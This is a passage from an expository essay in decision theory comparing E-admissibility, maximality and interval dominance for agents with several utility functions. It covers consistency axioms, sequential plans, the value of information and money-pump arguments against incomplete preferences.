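Several philosophers doubt that a common scale exists. John Broome argues that most theories of value have their own units, which may be incomparable. Sen made a similar complaint about equal ranges in 1970, pointing out that other systems treat people just as symmetrically. MacAskill and colleagues don't claim to refute this view. They say a normalisation could describe how theories really compare, or it could be a fair way to settle a conflict between theories that have no true exchange rate.

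A fair compromise is a reasonable aim for an agent that intends to add its utility functions together. But an agent that keeps a set of functions because it has no defensible way to trade them off seems to have less reason to adopt an exchange rate just to apply interval dominance.

If such an agent has no common scale and rejects an option only when interval dominance rejects it on every possible scale, it will never reject anything when its value set has at least two functions. This is because we can always add a large enough constant to one function that its lowest score on the menu exceeds another function's highest score there. Every option's highest score is then above every option's lowest score, so interval dominance rejects nothing on that scale.

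A rule might also reject an option if interval dominance rejects it on at least one scale. This rule is equivalent to maximality. If y dominates x, we can rescale each function so that x is worth 0 and y is worth 1, and interval dominance then rejects x. If nothing dominates x, interval dominance doesn't reject x on any scale, because it rejects only dominated options.

So interval dominance is a distinct rule for choosing with a value set only if a common scale exists. Even then, it ignores information that maximality uses, so it is hard to defend as more than a fallback for an agent that knows the intervals but not the functions behind them. It can still be used as a first screen without a common scale, because an arbitrary scale may leave more options for the next rule to check but can't remove one that maximality would keep.

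## How permissive the rules are and which consistency conditions they meet

For any menu, E-admissibility is the strictest of the three rules, maximality comes next, and interval dominance is the most lenient. In the running example, maximality permits one option that E-admissibility rules out, and interval dominance permits one more.

| Option | E-admissible under u₁ and u₂ alone | E-admissible with all averages | Maximal | Permitted by interval dominance |
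|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| g | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| c | no | yes | yes | yes |
| h | no | no | yes | yes |
| d | no | no | no | yes |
| e | no | no | no | no |

The order holds for every menu and value set, for these reasons:

1. If x is best under a function in U, that function also belongs to the convex hull of U, so x is still E-admissible after we add the averages.
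2. Suppose x is best under some weighted average v. An option that dominated x would score higher under every function in U, and therefore under v as well, which is impossible. So x is maximal.
3. Interval dominance rejects only dominated options, as the previous section showed, so it permits every maximal option.

### When the rules agree

If the value set contains a single function, each option's highest and lowest scores are the same, and all three rules permit the options with the highest expected utility.

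On a menu of two options, E-admissibility and maximality permit the same options, because each rule permits an option if at least one function gives it at least as high a score as the other. Interval dominance can permit more, as it does on a menu of h and d.

As shown earlier, E-admissibility and maximality also agree when the menu contains every mixture and the value set is convex and compact. Interval dominance can still differ from them under these conditions. If we add every mixture of the six options, the greatest low is still 0.6, so interval dominance still permits d.

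De Bock (2020) proves in *Archimedean Choice Functions* that, for sets of probabilities, E-admissibility and maximality agree on all finite menus only if the set has a single member. An example shows why a second member makes a difference. Suppose a menu contains an option at (0.5, 0.5) and rivals at (0.6, 0.4) and (0.41, 0.61). Neither rival dominates the option, so it is maximal. But the first rival beats it whenever the weight on u₁ is above 0.5, and the second whenever that weight is below 0.55, so it is never best and therefore not E-admissible.

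### Troffaes's six bets

Earlier sections used several of the six bets in Troffaes's coin example, in which the chance of heads is between 0.28 and 0.7.

| Bet | Heads | Tails | Expected payoff | Permitted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.8 | all three rules |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.2 to 2.88 | all three rules |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.7 | all three rules |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.3 | none |
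| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | maximality and interval dominance |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.932 to 2.78 | interval dominance only |

Bet 2 is best if the chance of heads is below 0.4, bet 3 if it is between 0.4 and two thirds, and bet 1 if it is higher. Bet 5 is never best, because bet 2 beats it whenever the chance is below 0.4125 and bet 3 beats it whenever the chance is above 0.35. But neither beats it across the whole range, so bet 5 is maximal. An agent who takes bet 2 with probability 0.2 and bet 3 otherwise has an expected payoff of 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails. If the agent kept only the two extreme probabilities, 0.28 and 0.7, E-admissibility would reject bet 3 as well, just as it rejects c when the value set contains only u₁ and u₂.

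An agent that maximises its worst-case expected payoff picks bet 5, and one that maximises its best-case expected payoff picks bet 2. Troffaes proves that a best-case choice is always E-admissible. Worst-case choices are always maximal, but some, such as bet 5, are not E-admissible.

He also points out that under all three rules, the permitted set never grows when the set of probabilities shrinks. The same holds for value sets. With fewer functions, an option has fewer chances to come first (E-admissibility), a rival needs to beat it under fewer functions to dominate it (maximality), and no option's highest value can rise or lowest value fall (interval dominance). If a designer narrows the weight on u₁ to between 0.45 and 0.55, all three rules permit only c. An agent whose incompleteness is tentative can therefore discard an option that isn't permitted now, knowing that narrowing its value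 set later would not make the option permitted.

Worst-case choice lacks this property. With all the averages in the value set, it selects c from the six options. If the agent then decides that u₁ should have a weight of at least 0.8, the rule selects f, which it did not select before.

When Decadt and colleagues know only some of the options a person rejects, they use the largest set of probabilities that fits this information, because a larger set never leads to more rejections.

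### How choices from different menus fit together

Social choice theorists have a standard list of conditions on how a choice function should behave when the menu changes. Interval dominance meets the conditions marked "yes" below only if the utility functions are on a fixed common scale.

| Condition | E-admissibility | Maximality | Interval dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | yes | yes | yes |
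| Gamma | no | yes | yes |
| Aizerman's condition | yes | yes | yes |
| Path independence | yes | yes | yes |
| Beta | no | no | no |
| Independence under mixing | yes | yes | no |

The condition Sen called *alpha* requires that an option rejected from one menu also be rejected from any larger menu that includes all of the first menu's options. All three rules meet it, because the options that ruled out the rejected one are still available. Huntley and Troffaes (2011) report in *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions* that other writers have called this condition independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it is not the condition of that name in Arrow's theorem.

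Two procedures from earlier sections violate alpha: choosing among E-admissible options by security, and applying interval dominance after rescaling the utility functions to fit each menu. Under either procedure, adding an option to the menu can make a previously rejected option permitted.

*Gamma* is the condition that an option permitted in two menus is also permitted in their union. E-admissibility violates it for the options f, c and h. When the value set includes all the averages, E-admissibility permits h on a menu of f and h and on a menu of c and h, but rejects it from a menu of all three, because no single weight makes h the best of the three. Maximality and interval dominance always satisfy Gamma, because they reject an option only if a single rival beats it, and that rival would also be on one of the two smaller menus, where the option would already have been rejected.

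Sen proved in 1971 that a choice function meets both alpha and gamma exactly when some relation between pairs of options accounts for all its choices, as *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) explains. For maximality, the relation is dominance. No such relation exists for E-admissibility, so a complete record of an agent's choices from pairs doesn't determine which options the agent would permit from a menu of three.

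*Aizerman's condition* says that deleting rejected options never makes another rejected option permitted. Together with alpha, it means that deleting rejected options leaves the permitted set unchanged. All three rules meet the condition. Under E-admissibility, every function's favourite is permitted and so stays on the menu. Under maximality, if a rejected option y dominates x, some permitted option dominates both, so x stays rejected when y is deleted. Under interval dominance, the option with the greatest low is always permitted, so the deletions don't change the threshold for rejection.

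The condition applies only when the deleted options are rejected ones. Deleting h, which is maximal, makes d maximal, because only h dominates d. E-admissibility rejects h, so deleting it does not change whether d is chosen. *On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions* (2022) shows that alpha, gamma and a condition similar to Aizerman's hold together exactly when the relation behind the choices has a transitive strict part. Dominance and interval dominance are both transitive.

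*Path independence*, which the economist Charles Plott studied in 1973, concerns agents that work through a long menu in batches:

C(A ∪ B) = C(C(A) ∪ C(B)).

A rule is path independent if applying it to separate batches of options, and then to the survivors, gives the same result as applying it to all the options at once. Suppose the batches are f, h and d, and g, c and e. Maximality rejects d from the first batch and e from the second, and permits all four survivors in the final round. E-admissibility keeps the same four at first, but then rejects h because both f and c are now on the menu. Interval dominance rejects only e, in the first round. All three results match the table at the start of this section. Huntley and Troffaes note that path independence is equivalent to alpha and Aizerman's condition together, so all three rules have it.

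*Choice and Market Design* (Alva and Doğan 2021) presents a theorem by Aizerman and Malishevski. With finitely many options, a choice function is path independent exactly when there is a list of rankings such that it permits whatever comes first on at least one of them. Maximality is path independent, so it has such a list, which consists of every ranking that places each option above those it dominates. One of these rankings is h, f, c, g, d, e. E-admissibility doesn't count this ranking, because no weighted average of u₁ and u₂ puts h first.

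*Beta* requires that if a rule permits two options on a menu and one of them on a larger menu, it must also permit the other on the larger menu. All three rules fail it. Each permits both f and h when they are the only options. If we add an option at (0.8, 0.8), each rule rejects h, which scores at most 0.75, but still permits f, which scores 1 under u₁.

Lecture slides from Columbia University divide the weak axiom of revealed preference, a standard test of consistent choice in economics, into two conditions, alpha and beta. A single utility function can represent an agent's choices exactly when those choices satisfy both conditions. Under beta, options permitted together count as equally good, so an agent with incomplete values has no reason to accept it.

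*Independence under mixing* extends von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom to choice functions. Suppose the agent gets g if a fair coin lands tails, whatever it chooses. If it would reject e when c is available, it should also reject "e on heads" when "c on heads" is available. The lottery with e has the utility vector (0.25, 0.65) and the lottery with c has (0.3, 0.8). The lottery with c is still better under both functions, so E-admissibility and maximality reject the lottery with e. But interval dominance permits it, because g's utility varies so much across the functions that the intervals now overlap.

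Huntley and Troffaes give an example with probabilities. One bet is worth exactly 1 and another between 2 and 3, so interval dominance rejects the first. After an even chance of a third bet, worth between 1 and 3, replaces half of each, the ranges are 1 to 2 and 1.5 to 3, and the rule permits both. (This failure matters most for plans with several steps, which the next section covers.)

### Axioms for E-admissibility

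The conditions so far describe how the rules behave. An axiomatisation instead lists conditions that only one kind of rule can satisfy.

Seidenfeld and colleagues begin with alpha and a version of Aizerman's condition, which let them compare whole menus. One menu is worse than another if the agent would reject every option in the first when the options in both are available. The two axioms make this relation transitive. In the running example, the menu containing only h is worse than the menu of f and c, although h isn't worse than f alone or c alone.

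They then add four requirements:

- *Independence*: mixing every option in both menus with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which menu is worse.
- *Mixtures*: if the agent would reject an option from the menu with all mixtures added, it also rejects the option from the original menu.
- *Continuity*: comparisons between menus carry over to the limits of sequences of menus, in a form weak enough to allow incomplete preferences.
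- *Dominance*: replacing an option with one that is at least as good in every state of the world never makes another rejected option permitted.

A rule satisfies these axioms if it permits exactly the options that are best under some probability/utility pair in a fixed set. Conversely, the axioms guarantee such a set, though the utilities in its pairs may be only almost the same in every state, as in these researchers' earlier work on preferences.

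Maximality violates the mixtures axiom. It rejects h when a mixture of f and c is on the menu, so the axiom requires it to reject h without the mixture too, but it doesn't. *Lexicographic choice functions* (2017) finds a similar conflict and leaves the mixing axiom out of its definition of a coherent choice function. Interval dominance also violates the axiom. On a menu of f, g and an option at (0.4, 0.4), it permits all three. A coin toss between f and g is worth 0.5 under both functions, so adding it makes the rule reject the third option.

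### Choice by pairs

De Bock gives axioms for both E-admissibility and maximality, which makes it easier to see how they differ. He interprets rejecting an option as believing that another option on the menu is better, meaning that swapping for it would be worth some positive price. The agent doesn't need to know which option that is or what the price is.

He calls a choice function Archimedean if it follows consistently from this interpretation. He proves that each such function corresponds to a family of sets of probability functions, and that it permits an option if, for at least one set in the family, no single rival has a higher expected utility under every probability function in that set. According to *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld*, a family with just one set gives maximality, and a family whose sets each contain just one probability function gives E-admissibility.

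Other families fall in between. Suppose an agent divides the averages of u₁ and u₂ into two sets, one where the weight on u₁ is at most 0.5 and one where it is at least 0.5. Option c beats h throughout the first set and f beats h throughout the second, so the agent rejects h. If it kept all the averages in one set, it would permit h.

Two further axioms single out the rules:

- *Binarity*: the agent permits an option from a menu exactly when it would permit that option against each rival separately. An Archimedean choice function is binary exactly when it is maximality for some set of probabilities.
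- *Mixing*: if a mixture of the rivals would give the agent grounds to reject an option, the rivals themselves already do. An Archimedean choice function has this property exactly when it is E-admissibility for some set of probabilities.

An Archimedean choice function that satisfies both binarity and mixing maximises expected utility under a single probability function. An agent whose set doesn't reduce to a single function must therefore give up at least one of these axioms, though the result doesn't settle which. Sen's view that the agent should be able to name a better option than any it rejects supports binarity, while Levi's view that it should reject any option that no evaluation ranks first supports mixing.

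In *Interpreting, axiomatising and representing coherent choice functions in terms of desirability*, De Bock and De Cooman (2019) use weaker axioms that do not require continuity. Each choice function that meets these axioms corresponds to a set of strict preference orders, which may be incomplete. The agent rejects an option if every order in the set ranks another option on the menu above it.

### From probabilities to utilities

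The nesting proof and the consistency conditions depend only on the options' scores, so it doesn't matter whether the scores vary because of probabilities or utilities. De Bock's axiomatisations need some translation before they apply to values. We can treat u₁, …, uₘ as the states of the world, value vectors as payoffs, and the weights in an average as probabilities. His results then cover value sets made up of weighted averages of those functions.

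His idea of a positive price doesn't need a common unit, even though it subtracts the same amount from an option's payoff in every state. He requires only that some positive amount exists. With finitely many utility functions, changing their units changes how small that amount must be, but not whether one exists.

A more serious difference is that the description of a bet includes the states of the world, whereas an observer is not given the list u₁, …, uₘ. Heller (2012), in *Justifiable choice*, avoids this problem by working directly with choices among lotteries. He keeps the standard axioms of expected utility but replaces the weak axiom of revealed preference. He calls x inferior to y if the agent never chooses x from a menu that contains y or has y as a mixture of its options. Under his new axiom, the agent must be willing to choose an option unless it is inferior to some mixture of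 the options on the menu. Option h is inferior to the mixture of 55 per cent f and 45 per cent c, so the agent may reject h.

Heller proves that there is then a unique convex set of utility functions such that the agent chooses exactly the options that are best under at least one of them. This is E-admissibility for values, with the value set derived from the agent's choices. Convexity comes from the new axiom. If the value set contained only u₁ and u₂, E-admissibility would break the axiom by rejecting c from a menu of f, g and c, although c isn't inferior to any mixture of the three. The official from the earlier section, who never chooses c when f and g are both available, breaks it in the same way, so anyone who finds the official's judgment reasonable should reject the axiom as a general requirement.

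## Choosing a whole plan or choosing step by step

When a decision comes in stages, as many do, an agent can choose a complete plan at the outset or apply its decision rule afresh at each stage. The two approaches give equally good results if the agent has a single utility function and known probabilities, but they can lead to different results if it has a set of utility functions.

### Decision trees and plans

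A decision tree lays out a problem in stages, branching at the agent's decisions and at chance events. In an example from *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions*, someone going for a walk in the Lake District can first buy a newspaper for the weather forecast, and must then decide whether to take a waterproof. With a waterproof, the walk is worth 10 in the rain and 15 in dry weather. Without one, it is worth 5 in the rain and 20 in dry weather. The forecast predicts rain with probability 0.6. The chance of rain is 0.7 if the forecast predicts it and 0.2 if it doesn't.

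A *plan* specifies what to do at every decision the agent might reach. The walker has six plans, four of which involve buying the newspaper. One of those four is to buy the newspaper and take the waterproof only if the newspaper predicts rain.

Backward induction finds the best plan by starting with the last decisions. After a forecast of rain, taking the waterproof is worth 11.5 and leaving it is worth 9.5. After a dry forecast, the values are 14 and 17. Following the forecast is therefore worth 0.6 × 11.5 + 0.4 × 17 = 13.7, minus the price of the newspaper. Without the newspaper, both choices are worth 12.5, so the walker should buy it if it costs less than 1.2.

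This method replaces each later decision with a single number, the value of the best option there. A permissive rule may leave several options that no single number can represent, so the agent has to keep a set of surviving plans instead:

1. At each of the last decisions, apply the rule and keep the options it permits.
2. Move back one stage, combine the survivors into longer plans, and apply the rule to those.
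3. Repeat until you reach the start.

If every path through the tree contains n decisions, each with at least two options, there are at least 2ⁿ plans. Discarding some of them early can save a lot of work. In another example from the same paper, a prospector deciding whether to drill for oil can first pay $10,000 for a test with three possible results. The prospector knows the probabilities only within certain ranges. There are ten plans, eight of which include the test. After the worst test result, maximality permits both drilling and not drilling, but after either of the others it permits only drilling. That leaves three plans to compare at the start, and drilling without a test dominates the other two. The test could only help by preventing a bad well after the worst result, and that benefit is worth at most about $2,100, less than the test's price.

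### Three kinds of sequential coherence

People can mean at least three different things when they call a rule coherent over a sequence of choices:

- *Agreement with backward induction*: working backwards gives the same permitted plans as applying the rule to all the plans at the outset.
- *Subtree perfectness*: if we take the permitted plans and look only at what they do from some later decision onwards, we get exactly what the rule permits when that decision is considered alone.
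- *Avoiding dominated results*: an agent that makes a permitted choice at every step never ends up with a result that is dominated by another plan it could have followed.

### When backward induction works

Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence*, prove that backward induction agrees with choosing a whole plan at the outset on every tree exactly when the choice function meets four conditions. The first two are alpha and the condition that deleting rejected options leaves the permitted set unchanged, and the previous section showed that all three rules meet both. The third applies independence under mixing to plans. If the rule rejects an option at a later decision, it must also reject that option as part of a larger plan, with the rest of the plan held fixed. The fourth is a technical condition about options that differ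 only on events that can no longer happen.

The two researchers checked these conditions for sets of probabilities, assuming finitely many states, exact utilities, and a closed convex set of probability functions that all give every state a positive probability. Under these assumptions, maximality and E-admissibility meet all four conditions, but interval dominance fails the one about larger plans.

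If the probabilities are known and the utilities form a set, we can prove the result for maximality and E-admissibility directly. Suppose a plan has a positive probability p of reaching some later decision, and the rule rejects the plan's continuation there. Among the plans that differ from it only after that point, each has a value vector equal to p times the value vector of its continuation, plus a vector that they all share. Multiplying every vector by p and adding the same vector to each doesn't change which options dominate which, or which is best under a given utility function. So the rule rejects the plan from this smaller set of plans and, by alpha, from the full menu. Working backwards therefore discards only plans that the rule would have rejected at the outset, and discarding them doesn't change which of the others it permits.

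This proof doesn't require a convex value set. It also allows the chances to depend on the agent's earlier decisions, whereas Huntley and Troffaes assume that decisions don't influence events.

Interval dominance fails even in a very small tree. Suppose that, with probability one half, the agent gets f, at (1, 0). Otherwise it chooses between x, at (0.5, 0.5), and y, at (0.2, 0.2). At that later decision, interval dominance rejects y, because y is worth at most 0.2 and x is worth at least 0.5. But the plans look different at the outset:

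| Plan | Under u₁ | Under u₂ | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| choose x if the choice arises | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| choose y if the choice arises | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.6 |

The intervals overlap, so interval dominance permits both plans. But the plan with x is better by 0.15 under both utility functions, so maximality and E-admissibility reject the plan with y.

An agent working backwards can still use interval dominance to discard plans if it applies a stricter rule, either maximality or E-admissibility, to the plans that remain at the end. *Normal form backward induction* proves that this gives the same answer as applying the stricter rule to every plan. As with a single decision, the agent can use any scale for this first screening, and it can change the scale from one stage to the next.

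### Subtree perfectness requires a complete ranking

Suppose the agent can take c, at (0.6, 0.6), or go on to a second decision between f, at (1, 0), and e, at (0.5, 0.3). At the outset, all three rules permit taking c or going on to choose f. They reject going on to choose e, because c is better than e under both functions. But when the second decision is considered alone, all three rules permit both f and e, because f is better under u₁ and worse under u₂. The plans permitted at the outset include only f at the second decision, so none of the rules is subtree perfect.

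*Characterizing Factuality in Normal Form Sequential Decision Making* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2009) gives an everyday example of the problem. Someone can have scones, or refuse them and choose between cake and ice cream. If they plan to refuse the scones and have ice cream, but would be equally willing to have cake when offered only cake or ice cream, then their choice of dessert depends on whether scones were once available.

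The two researchers prove, without assuming probabilities or utilities, that this problem arises for any choice function that doesn't come from a complete ranking of the options, with ties allowed. They also show that a complete ranking isn't enough to avoid it, because the rule must also make the same choices after other branches are added to the tree. In 2009 they knew of no non-trivial rule that met both requirements without relying on probability and expected utility. In his thesis, *Sequential Decision Making For Choice Functions On Gambles*, Huntley (2011) reports that none of the usual rules for sets of probabilities is subtree perfect on every tree, though some are on certain kinds of tree.

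Maximality and E-admissibility have a weaker version of the property. Whenever they permit a plan, they also permit each of its later steps when the agent reaches it. If an agent continued in order to choose f, f is still permitted. The problem is that e is now permitted too. Interval dominance lacks even the weaker property, since it permits the plan with y and then rejects y.

Huntley and Troffaes consider subtree perfectness desirable and advise careful thought before abandoning it. But an agent with incomplete values can satisfy it only by completing its ranking. The agent also has a good reason to treat the second decision differently depending on what came before. After giving up c, it can justify choosing f using u₁, but no function in its value set would justify giving up c to get e.

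### Ending up with a dominated result

In the same tree, an agent can make only permitted choices and still end up with a dominated result. It may go on to the second decision, because one permitted plan includes this step. There it applies its rule afresh, finds that e is permitted, and chooses it, although it could have had c, which is better under both functions.

An agent that picks a permitted plan and sticks to it avoids this. Huntley and Troffaes point out that only the agent's own resolve keeps it to the plan. Choosing at the outset is therefore most convincing when the agent can't change its mind, for example because it has given instructions to others. Another solution is a rule that takes account of the options the agent has already turned down. The next section covers such rules and the traders who try to exploit agents that lack them.

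### Hammond's argument for a complete ranking

The economist Peter Hammond used decision trees to defend the axioms of expected utility. He required behaviour to be *consistent*, his term for subtree perfectness when the agent makes each decision as it arises. He also required it to be *consequentialist*, meaning that two trees offering the same results must lead to the same permitted results. Together, these requirements imply that the agent has a complete ranking that satisfies versions of independence and the sure-thing principle.

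The earlier example shows why incomplete values conflict with the two principles. If c, f and e are available in a single decision, the agent may choose c or f. The tree with two decisions offers the same three results, so by consequentialism the agent should again end up with c or f. But by consistency, an agent that reaches the second decision should be free to choose f or e, as it would if that were the only decision.

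Someone who defends incomplete values can reject either principle. Without consistency, the agent's earlier options can affect what it may choose later, and without consequentialism, dividing a choice into stages can change which results are permitted. So Hammond's argument shows that incomplete values are irrational only if we have independent reasons to accept both principles.

In *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?*, Steele (2010) criticises Hammond's argument and proposes a related one that she thinks serves his purpose better. Her argument resembles a Dutch book, a series of bets that guarantees a loss, but spreads the choices over time. She notes that some people deny such losses matter, and turns to an argument by Teddy Seidenfeld that could still persuade them.

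### Giving up independence or giving up a complete ranking

In the Allais and Ellsberg paradoxes, many people make choices that violate the sure-thing principle. Theorists have often responded by dropping independence and keeping a complete ranking. Seidenfeld (1988), in *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"*, argues for dropping the complete ranking instead. According to the journal's *Editors note*, he argues that dropping independence leads to a kind of sequential incoherence, which Levi's way of dropping the complete ranking avoids. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld also conclude that independence is needed to prevent a form of Dutch book in sequential problems.

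Worst-case choice ranks all options by their lowest score, so its ranking is complete, but it violates independence. Suppose an agent flips a fair coin. On heads it gets f, and on tails it chooses between g, which scores (0, 1), and s, which scores (0.3, 0.3).

| Plan | Under u₁ | Under u₂ | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| choose g on tails | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| choose s on tails | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

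Before the toss, the agent prefers the plan with g. If the coin lands tails, it prefers s, because the lowest score of g alone is 0. If the agent can avoid the toss by taking a sure option at (0.2, 0.2), it does so, because it foresees that it would choose s on tails and therefore values the toss at 0.15. It gets 0.2 under both functions, although the plan with g is worth 0.5 under both.

Maximality and E-admissibility don't force an agent into this position, because the later steps of a permitted plan remain permitted. They may allow a dominated result, as with e, but the agent can always avoid one by following a permitted plan. In the coin example, worst-case choice leads to a dominated result unless the agent can stick to a plan that it will later want to abandon.

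Edward McClennen, who replied to Seidenfeld in the same journal, prefers to drop independence. An agent with enough resolve could choose g on tails because it had planned to. But if we accept resolve as a defence of worst-case choice, an agent with incomplete values can also use it to avoid choosing e.

The contrast is less favourable to Levi's full theory, which adds a second stage that uses security to choose among E-admissible options. Both plans in the table are E-admissible, and security selects the one with g. After tails, g and s are both E-admissible, but security selects s, so the second stage brings back the reversal.

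According to Steele, Seidenfeld's argument depends mainly on how an agent should model its later choice between branches it considers equally good. Worst-case choice ranks (0.3, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.3) as equal, since the lowest score of each is 0.3. But if the agent gets f on heads and one of these on tails, the lowest score is 0.45 with the first and 0.15 with the second. To value the whole tree, the agent needs to know which of the two it will choose, but it has no preference between them.

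This can't happen to an agent that compares whole value vectors. It considers two options equally good only if they have the same expected utility under every function, so exchanging them never changes a plan's value. Exchanging options that are merely unranked can change a plan's value, but the agent never assumed they were interchangeable.

The agent still needs a way to evaluate its later choice between unranked options. Seidenfeld's method, as Huntley and Troffaes describe it, treats that choice as a chance event with completely unknown probabilities. In the tree with c, f and e, going on is then worth between 0.5 and 1 under u₁ and between 0 and 0.3 under u₂. Taking c is worth 0.6 under both, so neither choice dominates the other, and the agent may go on and end up with e. So even if Seidenfeld is right that Levi's theory avoids one kind of incoherence, the agent may still get a dominated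 result. Steele finds Seidenfeld's argument much more persuasive than its critics have recognised, though she also considers ways to resist its conclusion.

### The value of free information

With one probability function and one utility function, an agent can put an exact value on information, which was 1.2 in the newspaper example. *Normal form backward induction* also considers a walker who allows a 10 per cent chance that the weather and forecast follow a completely unknown distribution. Under maximality, this walker should buy the newspaper if it costs less than 0.58, shouldn't if it costs more than 1.58, and may do either at prices in between.

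*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) explains that maximality and E-admissibility return sets of permitted plans, so they need a further convention to give a single value for information. One can instead calculate the usual value under each probability function and report the range. For a value set, the same approach gives one figure for each utility function, in that function's own units.

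Free information can't lower the highest expected utility an agent can achieve under any one function, since the agent can always ignore what it learns. But an agent with several functions may use the information badly. Suppose a closed box contains either a guitar, with utilities (1, 0) under two functions, or a camera, with utilities (0, 1), depending on a coin toss. The agent can take the box or $40, which has a utility of 0.4 under both functions. The box has an expected utility of 0.5 under both, so all three rules require the agent to take it.

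Now suppose the agent can look inside first at no cost. The guitar is better than $40 under u₁ and worse under u₂, while the camera is worse than $40 under u₁ and better under u₂. So whichever one the agent sees, all three rules permit it to take the money.

| Plan after looking | Under u₁ | Under u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| take the box whatever is inside | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| take $40 whatever is inside | 0.4 | 0.4 |
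| take the guitar, but $40 instead of the camera | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| take the camera, but $40 instead of the guitar | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Under each function, the best plan after looking is worth 0.7, so the information is worth 0.2. But the two functions favour different plans. An agent that decides only after looking might take the money in both cases, which leaves it 0.1 worse off under both functions than if it had never looked. An agent that uses maximality or E-admissibility to choose a plan before looking won't do this, because both rules reject the plan of always taking the money.

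When the agent has a set of probabilities, new evidence can widen the range of probabilities it gives an event, which statisticians call dilation. This can't happen with known probabilities, but the range of an option's expected utility can still widen. Before the agent looks, the box has an expected utility of exactly 0.5 under both functions. Afterwards, its expected utility ranges from 0 to 1, whichever prize is inside.

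Under worst-case choice, this gives the agent a reason to refuse the information. After looking, the agent would take the money, because each prize has a lowest score of 0. If it foresees this, it assigns a value of 0.4 to looking and 0.5 to not looking, so it would even pay a few dollars to keep the box closed.

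## Money pumps and rules that remember past choices

Suppose an agent holds option A, with the value vector (1, 0). A trader offers to swap A for B, with the vector (0, 1), and then B for A⁻, a slightly worse version of A with the vector (0.9, −0.1).

| Trade | Change under u₁ | Change under u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A for B | −1 | +1 |
| B for A⁻ | +0.9 | −1.1 |
| Both trades | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Maximality and E-admissibility agree on menus of two options, and they permit each trade because one function ranks the new option higher. But an agent that makes both trades ends up with A⁻ when it could have kept A, which dominates A⁻. This is a *money pump*, a series of trades in which an agent pays for something it could have kept for free. The earlier tree in which the agent gave up c and ended up with e has the same structure, except that here a trader profits from the mistake.

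The trader can also repeat the scheme, making each new offer a little worse than the last. The agent might move from (1, 0) to (−0.1, 0.9), then to (0.8, −0.2), then to (−0.3, 0.7), and so on. Both rules permit each swap because it gains 0.9 under one of the functions, and the losses have no limit.

### Forced losses and permitted losses

An agent with cyclic preferences is in a worse position than the agent in the table. If it prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, a trader can charge it for swaps that it strictly prefers to make. The agent in the table strictly prefers neither trade and could avoid the loss by refusing either one. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls a pump *forcing* if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step. He accepts that the pump in the table is non-forcing and would be a poor way for the trader to make money. If the agent stops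 at B, the trader has only exchanged B for A.

Gustafsson therefore looks for a pump that does force a loss. He first argues that the agent must refuse the trade of A for B, using four premises:

1. *Unexploitability*: it is irrational to pay knowingly for what you could have kept for free. Making both trades is therefore irrational.
2. *Rational decomposition*: if a sequence of choices is irrational, but the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
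3. *Separability*: only the options that are still available matter to a choice. After the first trade A is gone, and the agent can't rank A⁻ against B, so the second trade isn't irrational. The mistake must be the first trade.
4. *Future-choice independence*: whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the agent actually does later. The first trade is therefore irrational even if the agent would have stopped at B.

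The resulting principle of precaution forbids any step that might leave the agent worse off and can't leave it better off. An agent that follows it keeps A and avoids the first pump, but is exposed to a second. In this pump, the trader makes up to four offers for A and leaves as soon as the agent accepts one. The table shows what the agent does at each offer, working backwards from the last.

| Offer | Value vector | What the agent does |
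|---|---|---|
| 1: A⁻ | (0.9, −0.1) | accepts, because refusing might lead to A⁻⁻ |
| 2: A⁻⁻ | (0.8, −0.2) | may accept or refuse, because it can't rank A⁻⁻ against B |
| 3: B | (0, 1) | accepts, because refusing might lead to B⁻ |
| 4: B⁻ | (−0.1, 0.9) | may accept or refuse, because it can't rank B⁻ against A |

The agent accepts the first offer and ends up with A⁻, although it could have kept A by refusing all four. This time its preferences force the loss. Gustafsson adds the premise that if an agent's preferences force it to act irrationally in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation (*preferential invulnerability*). It then doesn't matter whether anyone ever meets such a trader. He concludes that rational preferences are complete. The argument also assumes that both A and B can get slightly worse without the agent being able to rank them, as they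 can here.

### Which premise to reject

Following the precaution principle is strange here, because the agent pays at the first offer to guard against its own later choices when it could refuse every offer. Both utility functions rank A above A⁻, so neither supports paying. Gustafsson replies that he assumes nothing about what the agent expects to do, so his premises are just as plausible if the agent is certain that it would choose well later. He is right that the principle follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects the principle must reject a premise.

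Wlodek Rabinowicz has challenged rational decomposition, in an example that Gustafsson discusses. Suppose an agent is undecided between the rankings given by u₂, which puts B first, then A, then A⁻, and u₁, which puts A first, then A⁻, then B. The first ranking supports swapping A for B and the second supports swapping B for A⁻, but neither supports doing both. So the sequence is irrational although each trade on its own is not. Gustafsson objects that the irrationality of a sequence can't guide an agent that makes only one choice at a time. If some rule required the agent to refuse the second trade, that trade would itself be irrational, and decomposition would hold.

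Such a rule would violate separability, which seems to be the weakest premise. A forum post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, makes a similar complaint about Gustafsson's argument against cyclic preferences: why should an agent that could look at the whole tree choose as if it had no memory? Gustafsson answers that A is a sunk cost by the time of the second trade. But the sunk-cost fallacy is letting a past loss override a present preference, as when someone sits through a bad film because the ticket was expensive. The agent here has no preference between B and A⁻, so using its memory of A to settle the choice overrides no preference and avoids a loss under both functions.

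### Refusing any trade that a utility function opposes

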